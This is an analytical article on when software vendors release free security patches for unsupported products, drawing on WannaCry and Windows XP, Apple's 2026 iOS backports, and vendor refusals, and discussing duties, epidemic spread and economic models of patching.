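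Microsoft says that the exploit in WannaCry did not work on Windows 10, so most of the 15% recorded as Windows 10 were probably healthy computers that shared a connection with an infected one. BitSight's data therefore support the finding that WannaCry mainly infected computers running Windows 7, but they don't provide a reliable share for XP.

Neither count explains why XP would have escaped. To find the reason, researchers at Kryptos Logic ran WannaCry on one laboratory machine and let it attack others. They first tested the attack through the SMB flaw alone, then installed the DoublePulsar backdoor on the target machines by hand so that WannaCry only had to deliver its files.

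| Target | Attack through the SMB flaw | Attack with the backdoor already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Windows XP, Service Pack 2 | No infection | Repeated crashes, no infection |
| Windows XP, Service Pack 3 | Occasional crash, no infection | Repeated crashes, no infection |
| Windows 7, 64-bit | Infected after several attempts | Infected |
| Windows Server 2008 | Others reported infections, but the researchers could not reproduce one | No result given |

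XP had the flaw, but WannaCry's version of the exploit tended to crash XP machines before the ransomware could start. BusinessLive reported that the British consulting firm MWR InfoSecurity also saw XP machines crash in its tests. A crashed machine cannot pass the worm on, so XP computers probably did little to spread WannaCry, even where there were many.

The Kryptos Logic experiment used only a few machines with freshly installed systems. The exploit depends partly on chance, and WannaCry stops trying an address after five attempts. The researchers also failed to infect Server 2008, which the exploit was designed to attack, so a failure in this laboratory does not prove that a system was safe. XP was not immune to the ransomware itself, which encrypted the files as usual when the researchers started it directly on an XP machine.

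NHS Digital told the National Audit Office that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7 without the March patch and that XP machines were in the minority. The National Audit Office gives no number for either group. More than 90% of NHS devices ran Windows 7 and about 5% ran XP, so most infected devices would have run Windows 7 even if WannaCry had infected both systems equally easily. The NHS evidence alone therefore can't show that XP was harder to infect. Still, replacing every XP machine would not have protected most of the devices that were infected.

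These sources have different weaknesses, but they all indicate that most infected computers ran Windows 7. The laboratory crashes also give a good technical reason for the low XP counts. XP's exact share of the infections remains unknown, but it was very likely small. Most victims had a supported version of Windows but had not installed the free patch. Ziv Mador, a security researcher quoted by BusinessLive, said the reasons included not knowing about the risk, being short of staff and fearing interruptions to important work.

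### What an earlier XP patch could have changed

If Microsoft had given the patch to all XP users on 14 March, the attack would probably have changed very little, because WannaCry seldom infected XP over the network. The patch repaired only the SMB flaw, so it would not have protected anyone who ran the ransomware directly. Its main benefit in May would have been to stop XP machines from crashing. Such crashes could matter a great deal in a hospital, but nobody seems to have counted them.

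Many XP owners would not have installed it in time anyway. Organisations typically took three months before at least half of them had installed a major security patch, according to a Verizon report cited by BusinessLive, and WannaCry arrived after less than nine weeks. XP owners would also have had to find out that a new patch existed, three years after the monthly updates had stopped. Some hospital scanners had XP built in, and trusts had to wait for the manufacturer to update them. These manufacturers often gave poor support, according to the National Audit Office. Trusts could have protected these machines without a patch by isolating them from the rest of the network.

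Releasing the XP patch in March would have added little security risk. Publishing a patch can reveal a flaw to attackers, but Microsoft had already revealed this one by patching Windows 7. Nobody knew in March that the first big attack would use an exploit that failed on XP, so the case for an early release rests on the danger XP users faced at the time, which was much greater than the damage they eventually suffered.

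The patch came too late to affect the main outbreak on 12 May. WannaCry had been spreading since the morning, and Hutchins registered the web address in the afternoon, hours before Microsoft published the patch. Even a noon release would have reached hospitals where staff were already disconnecting computers and shutting down email. The patch could not have recovered files that WannaCry had already encrypted.

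The patch was more useful against later threats. Raiu suspected that Microsoft was worried that somebody would rework the exploit to succeed on XP, and the company has since made further exceptions for XP when it saw a similar danger. MalwareTech warned the day after the attack that the kill switch would not stop a new version without the web check. Such a version would have left researchers no address to register. Other people soon released altered copies. On 15 May Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) described one that used a different address, and Check Point stopped it by registering that address too. Sophos later reported that researchers had shut down the few variants of those days in the same way.

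The original kill switch worked only while its web address stayed online, and attackers repeatedly flooded the address with traffic to knock it offline. WannaCry could not reach the address through a proxy, an intermediary computer that some networks use for web traffic, so it could still encrypt files on those networks unless an administrator set up a local substitute. Kryptos Logic saw one organisation go from a single infection on 18 May to nearly 150,000 contacts with the kill switch a week later. WannaCry later forced the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to suspend production, according to Kaspersky. A patched machine did not depend on the address, because WannaCry could no longer get in through the SMB flaw.

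On 27 June 2017 another destructive program, NotPetya, attacked through the EternalBlue and EternalRomance exploits. MS17-010 blocked both, so XP computers with the free May patch were protected against them. But NotPetya also stole passwords from infected computers (Microsoft, 2017), and CISA lists two legitimate Windows administration tools among its ways of spreading. With a stolen administrator password, it could use those tools to take over a fully patched machine on the same network.

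## When vendors make an exception

On 13 June 2017, a month after WannaCry and two weeks before NotPetya, Microsoft released another set of free patches for Windows XP. It made a further exception for XP in 2019, and Apple did something similar for old iPhone software in 2026. But vendors have also refused to fix flaws that attackers were already using. Within one two-week period, Microsoft both made an exception and refused to fix such a flaw. Vendors tend to explain each decision separately, so finding a general rule requires comparing them.

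### What counts as an emergency patch

An emergency patch is a free fix that a vendor releases after support has ended, as an exception to its policy. Users of old software also receive other fixes that are easy to confuse with emergency patches.

Paid extended support reaches only customers who pay or enrol. A last scheduled fix arrives while the product is still supported. *The Backport Myth* (Bissett, 2026) points out that support for SharePoint 2016 and 2019, which organisations use to share documents, ended on 14 July 2026. Microsoft issued its monthly security updates the same day, so both versions got patches on their final day of support. Someone who misread the dates might mistake those patches for an exception.

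In a quiet backport, the vendor fixes an expired version without presenting the fix as an exception. Some expired versions of Drupal, a free program for building websites, get "best effort" security fixes this way. A quiet backport is as good for the owner as an emergency patch, provided the owner hears about it.

Some free fixes released after the end of support don't concern security. Microsoft's last free update for Windows 7, in January 2020, turned some people's desktop wallpaper black. According to TechRadar's *Windows 7 support may be over*, Microsoft at first planned to fix this only for paying customers, then changed its mind. Windows Central's *Microsoft issues fix for wallpaper bug on Windows 7* explains that Microsoft made the fix free because its own update had caused the bug.

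### Microsoft's exceptions for Windows XP

Microsoft made its first exception for XP on 1 May 2014, 23 days after support ended. Attackers had found a flaw in Internet Explorer that let them run programs on a computer when its user opened a malicious web page. *Security update released to address recent Internet Explorer vulnerability* (Childs, 2014) announced that XP users would get the patch too, but still urged them to move to a newer version of Windows.

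Windows XP still had more than 26% of the market. Microsoft said it made the exception because of "the proximity to the end of support", according to The Next Web (2014). The company also said there had been very few attacks and that concerns were "frankly, overblown".

Twelve days later, Microsoft's monthly updates fixed another Internet Explorer flaw, which Google researchers had already seen in targeted attacks. XP users did not get that patch, as Emsisoft's *Patch Tuesday* noted at the time. XP was then 35 days past its end of support, and it is hard to see why 23 days was close enough to justify an exception but 35 was not.

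In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers published a set of stolen exploits. Microsoft listed twelve of them in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) and said it had already dealt with nine. The other three worked only on products Microsoft no longer supported, and it told people still using those products to upgrade. In June, it reversed that decision and patched all three flaws for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003.

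Microsoft also patched a fourth flaw, one of the nine it had said in April were solved. It had removed that flaw before releasing Windows Vista, so every supported version was safe, but XP still had it.

WannaCry had happened in between. Microsoft (2017) attributed the change to an elevated risk of destructive attacks by governments or people copying them. The accompanying security advisory has 15 entries for flaws that Microsoft presumed were "at risk of imminent attack". Twelve applied to ordinary XP machines with Service Pack 3. Of these, two dated from the years when XP had support and one was the WannaCry patch from May, so nine were new to most XP owners.

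Microsoft's (2017) descriptions show that many of these flaws could not have let a worm like WannaCry spread. One could be exploited only if the victim opened a malicious web page or document. Another affected only machines that accepted remote connections with smart-card logins, and few home PCs would have been set up that way. Microsoft was evidently willing to patch XP against less dramatic attacks once it thought they were likely.

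XP users had to find, download and install the June patches by hand. Microsoft (2017) noted that the update did not check for Windows Genuine Advantage, its test of whether a copy of Windows was licensed, so people with pirated copies could also install the patches. This suggests that Microsoft was mainly trying to reduce the number of vulnerable machines on the internet.

In May 2019 Microsoft patched Windows XP and Server 2003 against a flaw known as BlueKeep before it had seen any attack. The flaw was in Remote Desktop Services, which lets someone control a Windows computer from another one. An attacker needed neither a password nor any action by the user, so a worm could use the flaw to spread from computer to computer. In *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)*, Microsoft judged it "highly likely" that somebody would write an exploit and called patching the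 two systems an "unusual step".

Microsoft released the Windows XP patches at the same time as those for Windows 7 and other supported versions. If it had patched only Windows 7, attackers could have studied that patch to find the flaw in XP, which would have put XP owners at greater risk. In 2017, XP owners had waited 59 days longer than users of supported versions for the SMB patch.

XP owners also had fewer ways to protect themselves without a patch. The NSA's *Patch Remote Desktop Services on Legacy Versions of Windows* (2019) recommended a setting that requires users to log in before they can reach the flawed code, but listed it only for Windows 7 and two server versions. XP owners could turn off Remote Desktop Services or block it at the firewall. The NSA warned in June that potentially millions of machines were still vulnerable. That figure includes supported versions, and nobody seems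 to have published one for XP alone.

### Apple's fixes for old iPhones

Apple faced two exploit kits in early 2026. An exploit kit identifies a visitor's device and picks an attack that works on it from a ready-made collection. Each kit infected an iPhone when its owner opened a malicious or hacked website. Unlike a worm, neither kit spread from one phone to another.

The older kit, Coruna, contained 23 exploits and worked on versions 13 to 17.2.1 of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), a customer of a surveillance company was using it against chosen targets in early 2025. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals were running it on fake Chinese finance sites to steal cryptocurrency, attacking vulnerable iPhones in any country.

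Google published this account on 3 March 2026. Eight days later, Apple released new versions of iOS 15 and iOS 16 for phones that cannot run anything newer. *About the security content of iOS 15.8.7 and iPadOS 15.8.7* (2026) lists four fixes for the iPhone 6s and iPhone 7, with the date Apple first shipped each one in newer software. Those dates range from July 2023 to January 2024, so owners of these phones waited 26 to 32 months for the fixes.

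The iPhone 8 and iPhone X needed only one of the four fixes, according to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 16.7.15 and iPadOS 16.7.15* (2026). Apple did not patch iOS 13 or 14. Apple's *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks* (2026) explains that people still on those versions had to install iOS 15 to get the protection. In March, Apple backported fixes for people who could not upgrade and told everyone else to upgrade.

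Apple dropped that distinction three weeks later because of the second kit, DarkSword. It worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7, and several surveillance companies and suspected state groups had been using it since at least November 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026). One version copied messages, saved passwords and location history from the victim's phone. Apple had fixed all six of the flaws involved by iOS 26.3, and most of them earlier. (iOS 26 is the version after iOS 18. Apple skipped the numbers in between.)

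On 24 March Apple released iOS 18.7.7, but only for devices that could not run iOS 26. On 1 April it extended the update to people with newer phones who had stayed on iOS 18. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026) lists phones as recent as the iPhone 16. Six Colors (2026) reported that phones with automatic updates turned on could now install it without their owners doing anything.

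The people who received the iOS 18 update could have moved to iOS 26 for free but had chosen not to, some because they disliked its new design. MacRumors' *Apple Issues Rare iOS 18 Security Update to Protect Against DarkSword Exploit* (2026) called the release "highly unusual", because Apple normally uses security fixes to push people towards the newest version. iClarified's *Apple Issues Critical iOS 18.7.7 Security Update* (2026) reported that the code for DarkSword had appeared on public websites shortly before the release. Any competent criminal could then copy an attack that only a few groups had previously had.

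The iOS 18 release only partly fits the definition of an emergency patch. Apple was still maintaining iOS 18 for older phones, whereas Microsoft had abandoned XP. But iPhone 16 owners who stayed on iOS 18 had been missing fixes, so the effect on them was the same as if Apple had abandoned it.

### Refusals by D-Link, Microsoft and others

D-Link, a Taiwanese maker of network equipment, has repeatedly told owners of old products to replace them. In 2019 it declined to fix a flaw that let remote attackers take control of several of its routers, and CISA's *EOL D-Link Routers Vulnerable to Remote Command Execution* (2019) passed on the advice to buy supported ones. D-Link later left more than 60,000 storage devices unpatched, and soon afterwards it did the same with a group of routers, according to Tom's Hardware's *D-Link has another security flaw with older equipment that won't be repaired*.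 SecurityWeek reported that the company had discontinued four of those router models only in May of the same year.

In January 2026 D-Link confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in some of its old internet gateways. The company had stopped supporting the gateways more than five years earlier and said it would not release a patch, according to SecurityWeek. Owners have no newer software to install, so following D-Link's advice means buying another device.

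Some business vendors are just as blunt. Bissett quotes a Broadcom advisory that reads "No Patch Planned" for a flaw in ESXi 7.0, software that runs several virtual computers on one machine. Fortinet responded to a flaw in two old versions of its firewall software by telling customers to "Migrate to a fixed release".

Microsoft twice refused to make an exception for Windows 7 in early 2020, soon after support ended on 14 January. About one in four computers still ran it, according to *First Extended Security Updates Are Out for Windows 7* (Shaikh, 2020). In February Microsoft patched an Internet Explorer flaw that attackers had been using since January, but Windows 7 users got the patch only if they had bought Extended Security Updates. BetaNews' *Microsoft confirms that most Windows 7 users won't get a critical Internet Explorer security patch* reported that an outside company, 0patch, had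 already written its own fix.

In March Microsoft disclosed that attackers were exploiting flaws in the way Windows handles certain fonts. The attacks mostly affected Windows 7, according to CERT-EU's *Remote-Code-Execution Vulnerabilities in All Versions of Windows* (2020). Sophos' *Windows has a zero-day that won't be patched for weeks* explained that Windows 7 users without a paid agreement would again get no patch. Within about two months of the end of support, Microsoft had agreed to fix a wallpaper bug for all Windows 7 users for free but had declined to do the same for two sets of flaws under attack.

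### How often expired versions get a fix

Bissett's article also explains why endoflife.ai rejected roughly 88% of the candidates for its list of exploited flaws that remain unfixed in expired software versions. CISA keeps a catalogue of more than 1,600 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. In August 2026, Bissett compared the catalogue with the end-of-support dates of more than 500 products and found 624 pairs in which an exploited flaw might affect an expired version.

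Bissett then checked about 98 of the pairs by hand. A pair passed only if the vendor's advisory listed the expired version as affected and the vendor had fixed only supported versions. Pairs most often failed because the vendor had fixed the expired version too. Apache, for example, fixed a notorious 2023 flaw in its messaging program ActiveMQ on every expired version, and VMware patched two expired versions of its management software.

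The 88% is not the share of exploited flaws that vendors fix for free, because Bissett also rejected pairs in which only paying customers could get the patch or the vendor's advisory didn't mention the old version. The article gives no breakdown. Nobody can apply the percentage to the other 526 pairs either, because Bissett picked the 98 that looked most plausible. Attackers have used every flaw in the catalogue, which gives vendors an unusually strong reason to fix them, so the rate for ordinary flaws is probably much lower.

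The article includes a form for requesting extended-support options and prices. The website says that vendors don't pay for placement, but worry about old software may still bring it more enquiries. The main finding is easier to believe because it gives readers less reason to worry. The article's other claim, that free backports are becoming rarer, rests on only a few examples. Fortinet stopped backporting some fixes within two years, and Apache declined to fix old ActiveMQ versions for a 2026 flaw. Apple moved in the opposite direction that same year.

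### The criteria vendors appear to use

The cases look less consistent side by side than they do in the vendors' announcements.

| Case | Wormable? | Attacks known? | Users left | Fix already written? | Could users upgrade? | Free fix for all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XP, browser flaw, 1 May 2014 | No | Yes, a few | Over 26% of the market | No | Many could | Yes |
| XP, June 2017 | Some flaws | Exploits for some had leaked | About 8% of Windows PCs | For some flaws | Many could | Yes |
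| XP, BlueKeep, May 2019 | Yes | No | Unknown | No | Many could | Yes |
| Windows 7, browser flaw, February 2020 | No | Yes, limited | About a quarter of computers | Yes, for paying customers | Many could | No |
| iOS 15 and 16, March 2026 | No | Yes | Unknown | Only for newer versions | No | Yes |
| iOS 18 on newer phones, April 2026 | No | Yes | A sizeable number | Yes, a week earlier | Yes, for free | Yes |
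| D-Link gateways, January 2026 | Not reported | Yes | Unknown | No | Only by buying a new device | No |

A wormable flaw seems to be the strongest reason for an exception, since an infected XP machine endangers computers whose owners did everything right. This explains the BlueKeep patch and the May 2017 patch, but not the 2014 browser patch or any of Apple's exceptions.

Known attacks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a vendor to patch an unsupported product. Microsoft had seen none when it patched BlueKeep in unsupported versions of Windows, while D-Link did not patch its gateways even though they were under attack.

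The number of remaining users doesn't determine whether a vendor makes an exception, either. The Internet Explorer flaws of 2014 and 2020 are about as close to a controlled comparison as these cases offer. Attackers had made limited use of both, about a quarter of computers still ran the old system each time, and Microsoft released the patches 23 and 28 days after support ended. Microsoft gave the 2014 patch free to Windows XP users but didn't give the 2020 patch free to most Windows 7 users.

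Custom support for XP was priced for very large organisations, whereas in 2020 Microsoft was trying to sell Extended Security Updates to many more businesses. It may have refused because a free patch would have given those businesses less reason to pay, though it didn't say so.

An exception takes less work when the vendor has already written the patch. Apple had finished iOS 18.7.7 a week before it widened the release, and Microsoft's XP patch, released in May 2017, had been ready since February. But Microsoft also had patches ready for Windows 7 and released them only to paying customers, while Apple did the extra work of adapting old fixes for the iPhone 6s.

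Whether users could upgrade predicts Apple's decisions in March 2026, but not what Apple did three weeks later. It also doesn't predict what D-Link did, even though D-Link's customers had the strongest reason to stay on old software.

A combination of factors explains the exceptions better than any one alone. Microsoft and Apple seem most willing to make an exception when they expect attackers to hit many people soon and indiscriminately. That fits the June 2017 patches and those for BlueKeep, for Coruna after criminals took it up, and for DarkSword after its code leaked. It also fits Microsoft's refusal to make an exception for the Windows 7 browser flaw, where the known attacks were limited.

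The patch of 1 May 2014 is the awkward case, because Microsoft itself thought people were exaggerating the danger. Publicity probably mattered. That flaw had been in the news since late April, while the one Microsoft left unpatched on XP twelve days later had not been public before. But publicity is difficult to separate from danger, because exploit code published online makes a flaw both better known and easier to use.

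None of this helps much in predicting what D-Link or JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, will do. Bissett found that one exploited flaw affected nine versions of a JetBrains product, and that JetBrains had fixed it only in the current two. Companies with a firm cut-off may decide whether to release a patch based on the product's age, before anyone considers how bad the flaw is.

### Whether users can come to expect exceptions

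Microsoft has tried to stop people from counting on free patches. Microsoft (2017) said that the June release "should not be viewed as a departure from our standard servicing policies", but the company patched XP again less than two years later. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, which sells patch-management software, also warned customers not to treat the June release as "the new norm", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Addresses Nation-State Attacks in Security Release*.

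Windows XP users had little reason to expect a free patch for any particular flaw. Between May 2014 and May 2019, Microsoft released free XP fixes in four of about sixty months. Users had more reason to expect a patch for a wormable flaw, since Microsoft eventually patched XP against both WannaCry and BlueKeep, though the WannaCry patch came after the attack had started.

The XP patches proved to be an unreliable precedent for Windows 7 users. In January 2020, TechRadar recalled those patches and said "you never know" whether more exceptions would follow. The next month, most Windows 7 users did not get the Internet Explorer fix.

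Whether repeated exceptions entitle users to another one is a separate question. bit-tech's *Windows XP gets first post-EOL security patch* complained in 2014 that Microsoft had "set an awkward precedent", and a company's warnings do lose some credibility if it keeps acting against them. But Microsoft told XP users to upgrade each time it made an exception, and it left many other flaws unpatched in between. Users who followed the announcements therefore had fair notice, and the rest were probably not relying on them.

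Given Microsoft's record, it seems reasonable to expect the company to release a patch to everyone if it finds another wormable flaw in an old version of its software that millions of people still use, and has already written the patch for paying customers. Users still would not know when the patch would arrive.

Apple's notes on iOS 18.7.7 contain no warning like Microsoft's. Help Net Security's *DarkSword exploit forces Apple to loosen its patching policy* (2026) interpreted the release as a shift in Apple's long-standing approach. People who stay on an old iOS version therefore have somewhat more reason to hope that Apple will make another exception, but a single release is thin evidence of a new policy.

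## Does a vendor owe a fix after support ends

Microsoft described its free patches for Windows XP as voluntary exceptions. After WannaCry, some critics said it had owed XP users the patch all along, while others said it had owed them nothing. Software licences usually exclude liability for flaws, so the dispute was mostly about moral duty. It also involved factual questions, such as how much harm unsupported machines do to other people and whether free patches stop owners from upgrading.

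### The case for a duty and the objections

The case for a duty rests on five premises:

1. The vendor made the flaw.
2. Nobody else can readily repair it.
3. The vendor could foresee that people would go on using the product.
4. The flaw harms people who never chose to use the product.
5. One more fix would cost the vendor little.

If all five are true, the vendor can cheaply prevent harm that it helped to cause, and most people would say it should. But there is an objection to each of the five.

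The academic Zeynep Tufekci argued in a New York Times column, reprinted by Gulf News as *The world is getting hacked*, that the "money they made from these customers hasn't expired" and that Microsoft's responsibility for defects hasn't either. The usual reply is that every large program has flaws. In *Who Pays?* (2017), the Columbia University computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes that nobody will ever find the last flaw and that patches introduce new ones. On this view, XP's buyers got an imperfect product with a limited period of repairs. But if flaws are certain, Microsoft also knew when it sold XP that people would keep finding them after support ended. Lawfare's *Bad Code*, a series of articles on software liability, treats the difficulty of writing sound software as a reason to hold vendors more responsible for it.

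Windows users can't readily repair a flaw themselves because Microsoft keeps the source code, the form of the program that people can read and edit. The law professor Eban Moglen, quoted by Roberts, calls such software "an unsafe building material" for this reason. Owners can often avoid the flaw by upgrading, though, and the outside company 0patch wrote its own fix for Windows 7 in 2020. Vendors also become less able to make repairs over time. Bellovin notes that programmers need time to learn an unfamiliar program and must have all the tools that originally built it. A small vendor may have lost those tools or gone out of business. Microsoft didn't have this excuse in 2017, because it was still producing XP patches for paying customers.

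Microsoft clearly foresaw that some people would keep using XP, since it published *The Risk of Running Windows XP After Support Ends April 2014* (2013) almost eight months before the deadline. But the warning also gave users notice, which supports the view that Microsoft owed them no fix. Susan Bradley, a consultant who writes about Windows patches, took that view in Computerworld in June 2017. She argued that Microsoft's support terms were clear, that customers could buy more support, and that those who didn't had decided to accept the risk.

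This argument works well against a large company that read the notice and chose to save money, but poorly against a household or a small clinic, because custom support cost far more than they could afford. Home users of Windows 10 can enrol for extended updates for $30 or less, so those who know about the programme and decline it have a much weaker complaint.

Hospital patients whose appointments WannaCry disrupted had not agreed to any support terms. On the day of the attack, the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, blamed users who ran outdated systems or managed their security badly. Owners have a duty not to leave dangerous machines on the internet, but the vendor may have one too. Lawfare argues that the average user's security habits are too poor for a country to rely on customers to demand better software.

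The best argument for giving a patch away instead of selling it is that an unpatched machine can harm people other than its owner. Owners can weigh the price against the risk to their own machines, but they have little reason to pay to protect strangers. The argument doesn't cover flaws that mainly harm the owner, such as a browser flaw that lets a thief empty the owner's bank account.

The cost of fixing old software depends on how long the vendor must keep doing it. Bellovin divides a vendor's costs into the cost of developing the product and the cost of supporting it each year after an initial warranty period. The sale price covers development, but the number of years of support has no obvious limit. A desktop PC may last five or six years and a car for decades. Tufekci thought Microsoft could afford to help, since it had more than $100 billion in cash, but small developers often can't.

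Patches for old code also need testing, because one that works on an ordinary PC might freeze a hospital scanner. Engineers who do this work have less time for supported products. Chris Goettl of Ivanti told Computerworld that old platforms drag on a vendor "like a sea anchor".

One more patch may well cost the vendor little, especially if it has already written the patch, but a duty to fix every flaw for as long as anyone runs the product would amount to support without an end date. A reasonable duty would cover only exceptional flaws, most likely those that let an attacker use one person's computer to attack another's.

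### How unsupported machines endanger other people

A simple model with invented figures shows when an emergency patch against a worm also protects machines that don't have it. Suppose that each infected machine would infect three others, on average, if no machine had the patch. The worm's targets are random, so if only a share *v* of machines is vulnerable, each infected machine infects an average of 3*v* others. The worm spreads if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The number falls below 1 once more than two thirds of machines have the patch.

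Now suppose that 25% of machines are unsupported and have no patch. The other 75% are supported, and 60% of those have the patch. Supported machines without the patch make up 30% of the total, so 55% of all machines are vulnerable and each infected machine infects 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 others. The vendor releases an emergency patch, and half of the unsupported machines get it. The vulnerable share falls to 42.5% and each infected machine infects 1.28 others, so the worm still spreads.

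The same emergency patch does more if 80% of supported machines are already patched. It then lowers the average number of machines each infected machine infects from 1.2 to 0.83, which stops the worm.

| Supported machines with the patch | Emergency patch | Vulnerable machines | New infections per infected machine | Machines eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 55% | 1.65 | About 37% |
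| 60% | Yes | 42.5% | 1.28 | About 17% |
| 80% | No | 40% | 1.20 | About 13% |
| 80% | Yes | 27.5% | 0.83 | Very few |

The last column uses a standard epidemic formula, *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*), where *R* is the number of new infections per infected machine at the start and *z* is the share of vulnerable machines the worm eventually reaches.

An emergency patch can prevent many infections without stopping the worm. When 60% of supported machines have the patch, the emergency release cuts eventual infections from 37% of all machines to 17%, although only 12.5% of machines install it. More than half of the machines it saves never received it, but they escape infection because the machines that would have infected them are now protected.

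If owners of supported machines raise their patching rate from 60% to 80%, the number of new infections falls from 1.65 to 1.2, a slightly larger drop than the emergency patch produces. This partly supports the Niskanen Center's view.

Real outbreaks are more complicated. WannaCry tended to crash XP machines instead of spreading through them. A patch also has to arrive before the worm does, and probably fewer than half of owners would install one they had to find themselves.

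### Whether free patches discourage upgrading

Emergency patches may also create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when one expects someone else to bear part of the loss. In another example with invented figures, upgrading costs an owner 100 and staying on the old version brings an expected loss of 150, so upgrading is worth it. If the owner expects a free patch to prevent the loss half the time, the expected loss from staying falls to 75, and the owner stays. If *p* is the chance that a free patch prevents the loss, staying looks cheaper whenever *p* is above one third, because 150 × (1 − *p*) is then less than 100.

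Staying can make sense for the owner. If the vendor issues a patch half the time, the owner saves 25 by staying, although the vendor pays for the patches and strangers are at risk whenever no patch comes. But if patches come only one time in ten, the owner's expected loss is 135, and the owner should have upgraded. Free fixes for XP were rare, so anyone who counted on one for an ordinary flaw was too hopeful.

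Even experts can come to expect a fix after support ends. Bradley said that Microsoft owed users nothing, but he also told Computerworld that whenever customers are really getting hurt, "Microsoft does the right thing and protects us".

An emergency patch can also make an unsupported version look safer than it is. Schneier on Security's *Is Continuing to Patch Windows XP a Mistake?* quotes an essay that called the XP browser patch of May 2014 "the worst of all worlds" because it undermined IT staff who were trying to get rid of XP and gave users, at best, a few extra days of better security. That estimate was close, since XP missed another browser fix less than two weeks later.

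Ghoshal, Lahiri and Dey (2017), in *Drawing a Line in the Sand*, modelled a vendor that releases a new version and announces the end of support for the old one, which increases demand for the new one. The vendor then raises the price, and many customers decide not to upgrade. With so many people still on the old version, ending security support becomes too risky for the vendor's reputation, so it goes back on its announcement.

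In this model, the vendor's profit can rise when extending support becomes more expensive, presumably because customers are then more likely to believe the deadline. Customers as a group may also be better off if the vendor ends support as planned. This is an argument for a firm cut-off, though the model can't show how many real people put off upgrading because of a free patch.

Usage figures for XP don't settle that question. Krebs on Security (2014) called the first free patch, on 1 May 2014, "an unexpected twist", so few people had probably put off upgrading before then in the hope of getting it. *Three Months After Support Deadline, Windows XP Still No. 2* (Bekker, 2014) reports that XP had been losing a percentage point or more of web use each month since February, but that its share levelled off between May and June. The patch may have reassured people, but the owners most willing to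 upgrade had probably done so around the April deadline, which would have produced the same pattern.

Windows XP's market share fell from 7.04% to 5.66% in May 2017, the month of the WannaCry patch. The Asian Age's *Windows XP user count drops after WannaCry fiasco* called this the largest drop in a year and attributed it to the attack. Net Applications then put XP at 6.94% in June (Neowin, *Windows 7 loses market share in latest reports*, 2017) and 6.10% in July (Softpedia, *Stats show Windows 10 improved market share last month*, 2017).

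If these numbers come from the same series, as seems likely, XP's share grew by more than a fifth in June, which is hard to believe of a system from 2001. AskWoody's *Newly revised Net Applications numbers put Win7 usage share below 50%* (2017) noted that Net Applications later revised its usage figures. Statcounter's numbers were steadier. The Register's *How can you kill that which will not die?* (2017) gave XP 4.86% in June and 4.94% in July, down from 5.92% the previous November. An analyst at the research company Gartner thought the tiny July rise was probably caused by sampling.

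Moral hazard is a reasonable worry, but there is still no good evidence for it. No published study seems to separate the effect of a free patch from the effects of fear, publicity and the ordinary replacement of old PCs. The 2017 figures don't clearly show that the patches slowed XP's decline, but they are too rough to rule out a delay of a few months for some owners.

Refusing to patch old software doesn't make every user upgrade legally. Inderscience (2026) describes a survey of almost 300 users of a widely used PC operating system. Those who recognised planned obsolescence, a maker's practice of limiting a product's useful life, were more inclined to upgrade, but high costs and technical difficulties pushed some of them towards pirated copies.

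### Economic models of patching and liability

Terrence August and Tunay Tunca, who study the economics of software, have modelled who should pay for security. Like the worm example, their models assume that users who don't patch increase the risk to everyone else, and that many don't patch because testing and installing a patch takes time and money. The models don't deal specifically with versions past their end of support.

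August and Tunca (2006), in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, compared four policies: leaving the decision to users, making patching compulsory, paying a rebate to users who patch, and taxing use of the software. For software that a company sells, the rebate was best for both the vendor's profit and society when the security risk and the cost of patching were both high. When either was low, leaving the decision to users was better. For free software, a tax on use was best unless the risk and the cost of patching were both low, in which case a rebate was better. Compulsory patching did badly, and Government Technology reported that requiring patching in the user's contract doesn't work.

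A free patch may therefore not help enough. XP owners still had to find the patch, install it and deal with anything it broke. In the worm example, half of the unsupported machines remain vulnerable after the emergency patch. Paying their owners to install it might do more good than writing a second patch. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) proposes a different incentive, charging customers for the right to decide whether to install security updates.

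Vendors also have to decide whether to protect people who haven't paid. August and Tunca (2008), in *Let the Pirates Patch?*, modelled this choice for pirated copies. Withholding patches makes piracy less attractive, but it leaves more vulnerable machines on the network, which also harms paying customers. In their model, withholding was more profitable for the vendor when the security risk was high and enforcement against piracy was weak, or when many people were inclined to pirate. Giving patches to everyone was more profitable if they were cheap enough to install.

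The best policy for society sometimes differed from the one the vendor preferred. When enforcement was weak, giving everyone the patch could be best, even though a vendor facing high risk would prefer to withhold it. When enforcement was strong, restricting patches to paying customers could be best. In the model, a vendor could also withhold patches instead of making its software more secure, which could leave society much worse off.

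Restricting patches can increase piracy. Withholding them from pirates makes a legal copy more valuable than a pirated one, because pirates suffer more from attacks (Rahman, Kannan and Tawarmalani, 2006). But *Economic and Policy Implications of Restricted Patch Distribution* adds an attacker who chooses how much effort to make. The vendor may then raise its price to exploit the danger, and more people may use pirated copies than if the patch were free for everyone.

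Paid support for old versions creates a similar incentive, since people will pay more for patches if going without them is dangerous. But XP owners had already bought their copies, and in a 2014 speech published by Kill Screen, the security specialist Dan Geer found it ironic that freshly pirated copies of Windows got security updates while older, legally bought ones did not.

August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, compared three ways to make vendors more responsible. A vendor could compensate users for losses from zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before a patch exists. It could pay users' patching costs, or the government could set minimum security standards.

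Making vendors pay for losses mostly worked badly. In *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, August explains that a vendor facing such claims may invest more in security but also tends to price its software so that fewer people use it, which limits its exposure. Making vendors pay could still help in the long run if zero-day attacks were unlikely enough, but security standards could then help more, because vendors have too little incentive to invest in security. If zero-day attacks were common and patching was not too expensive, the best policy was for the vendor to pay part of users' patching costs.

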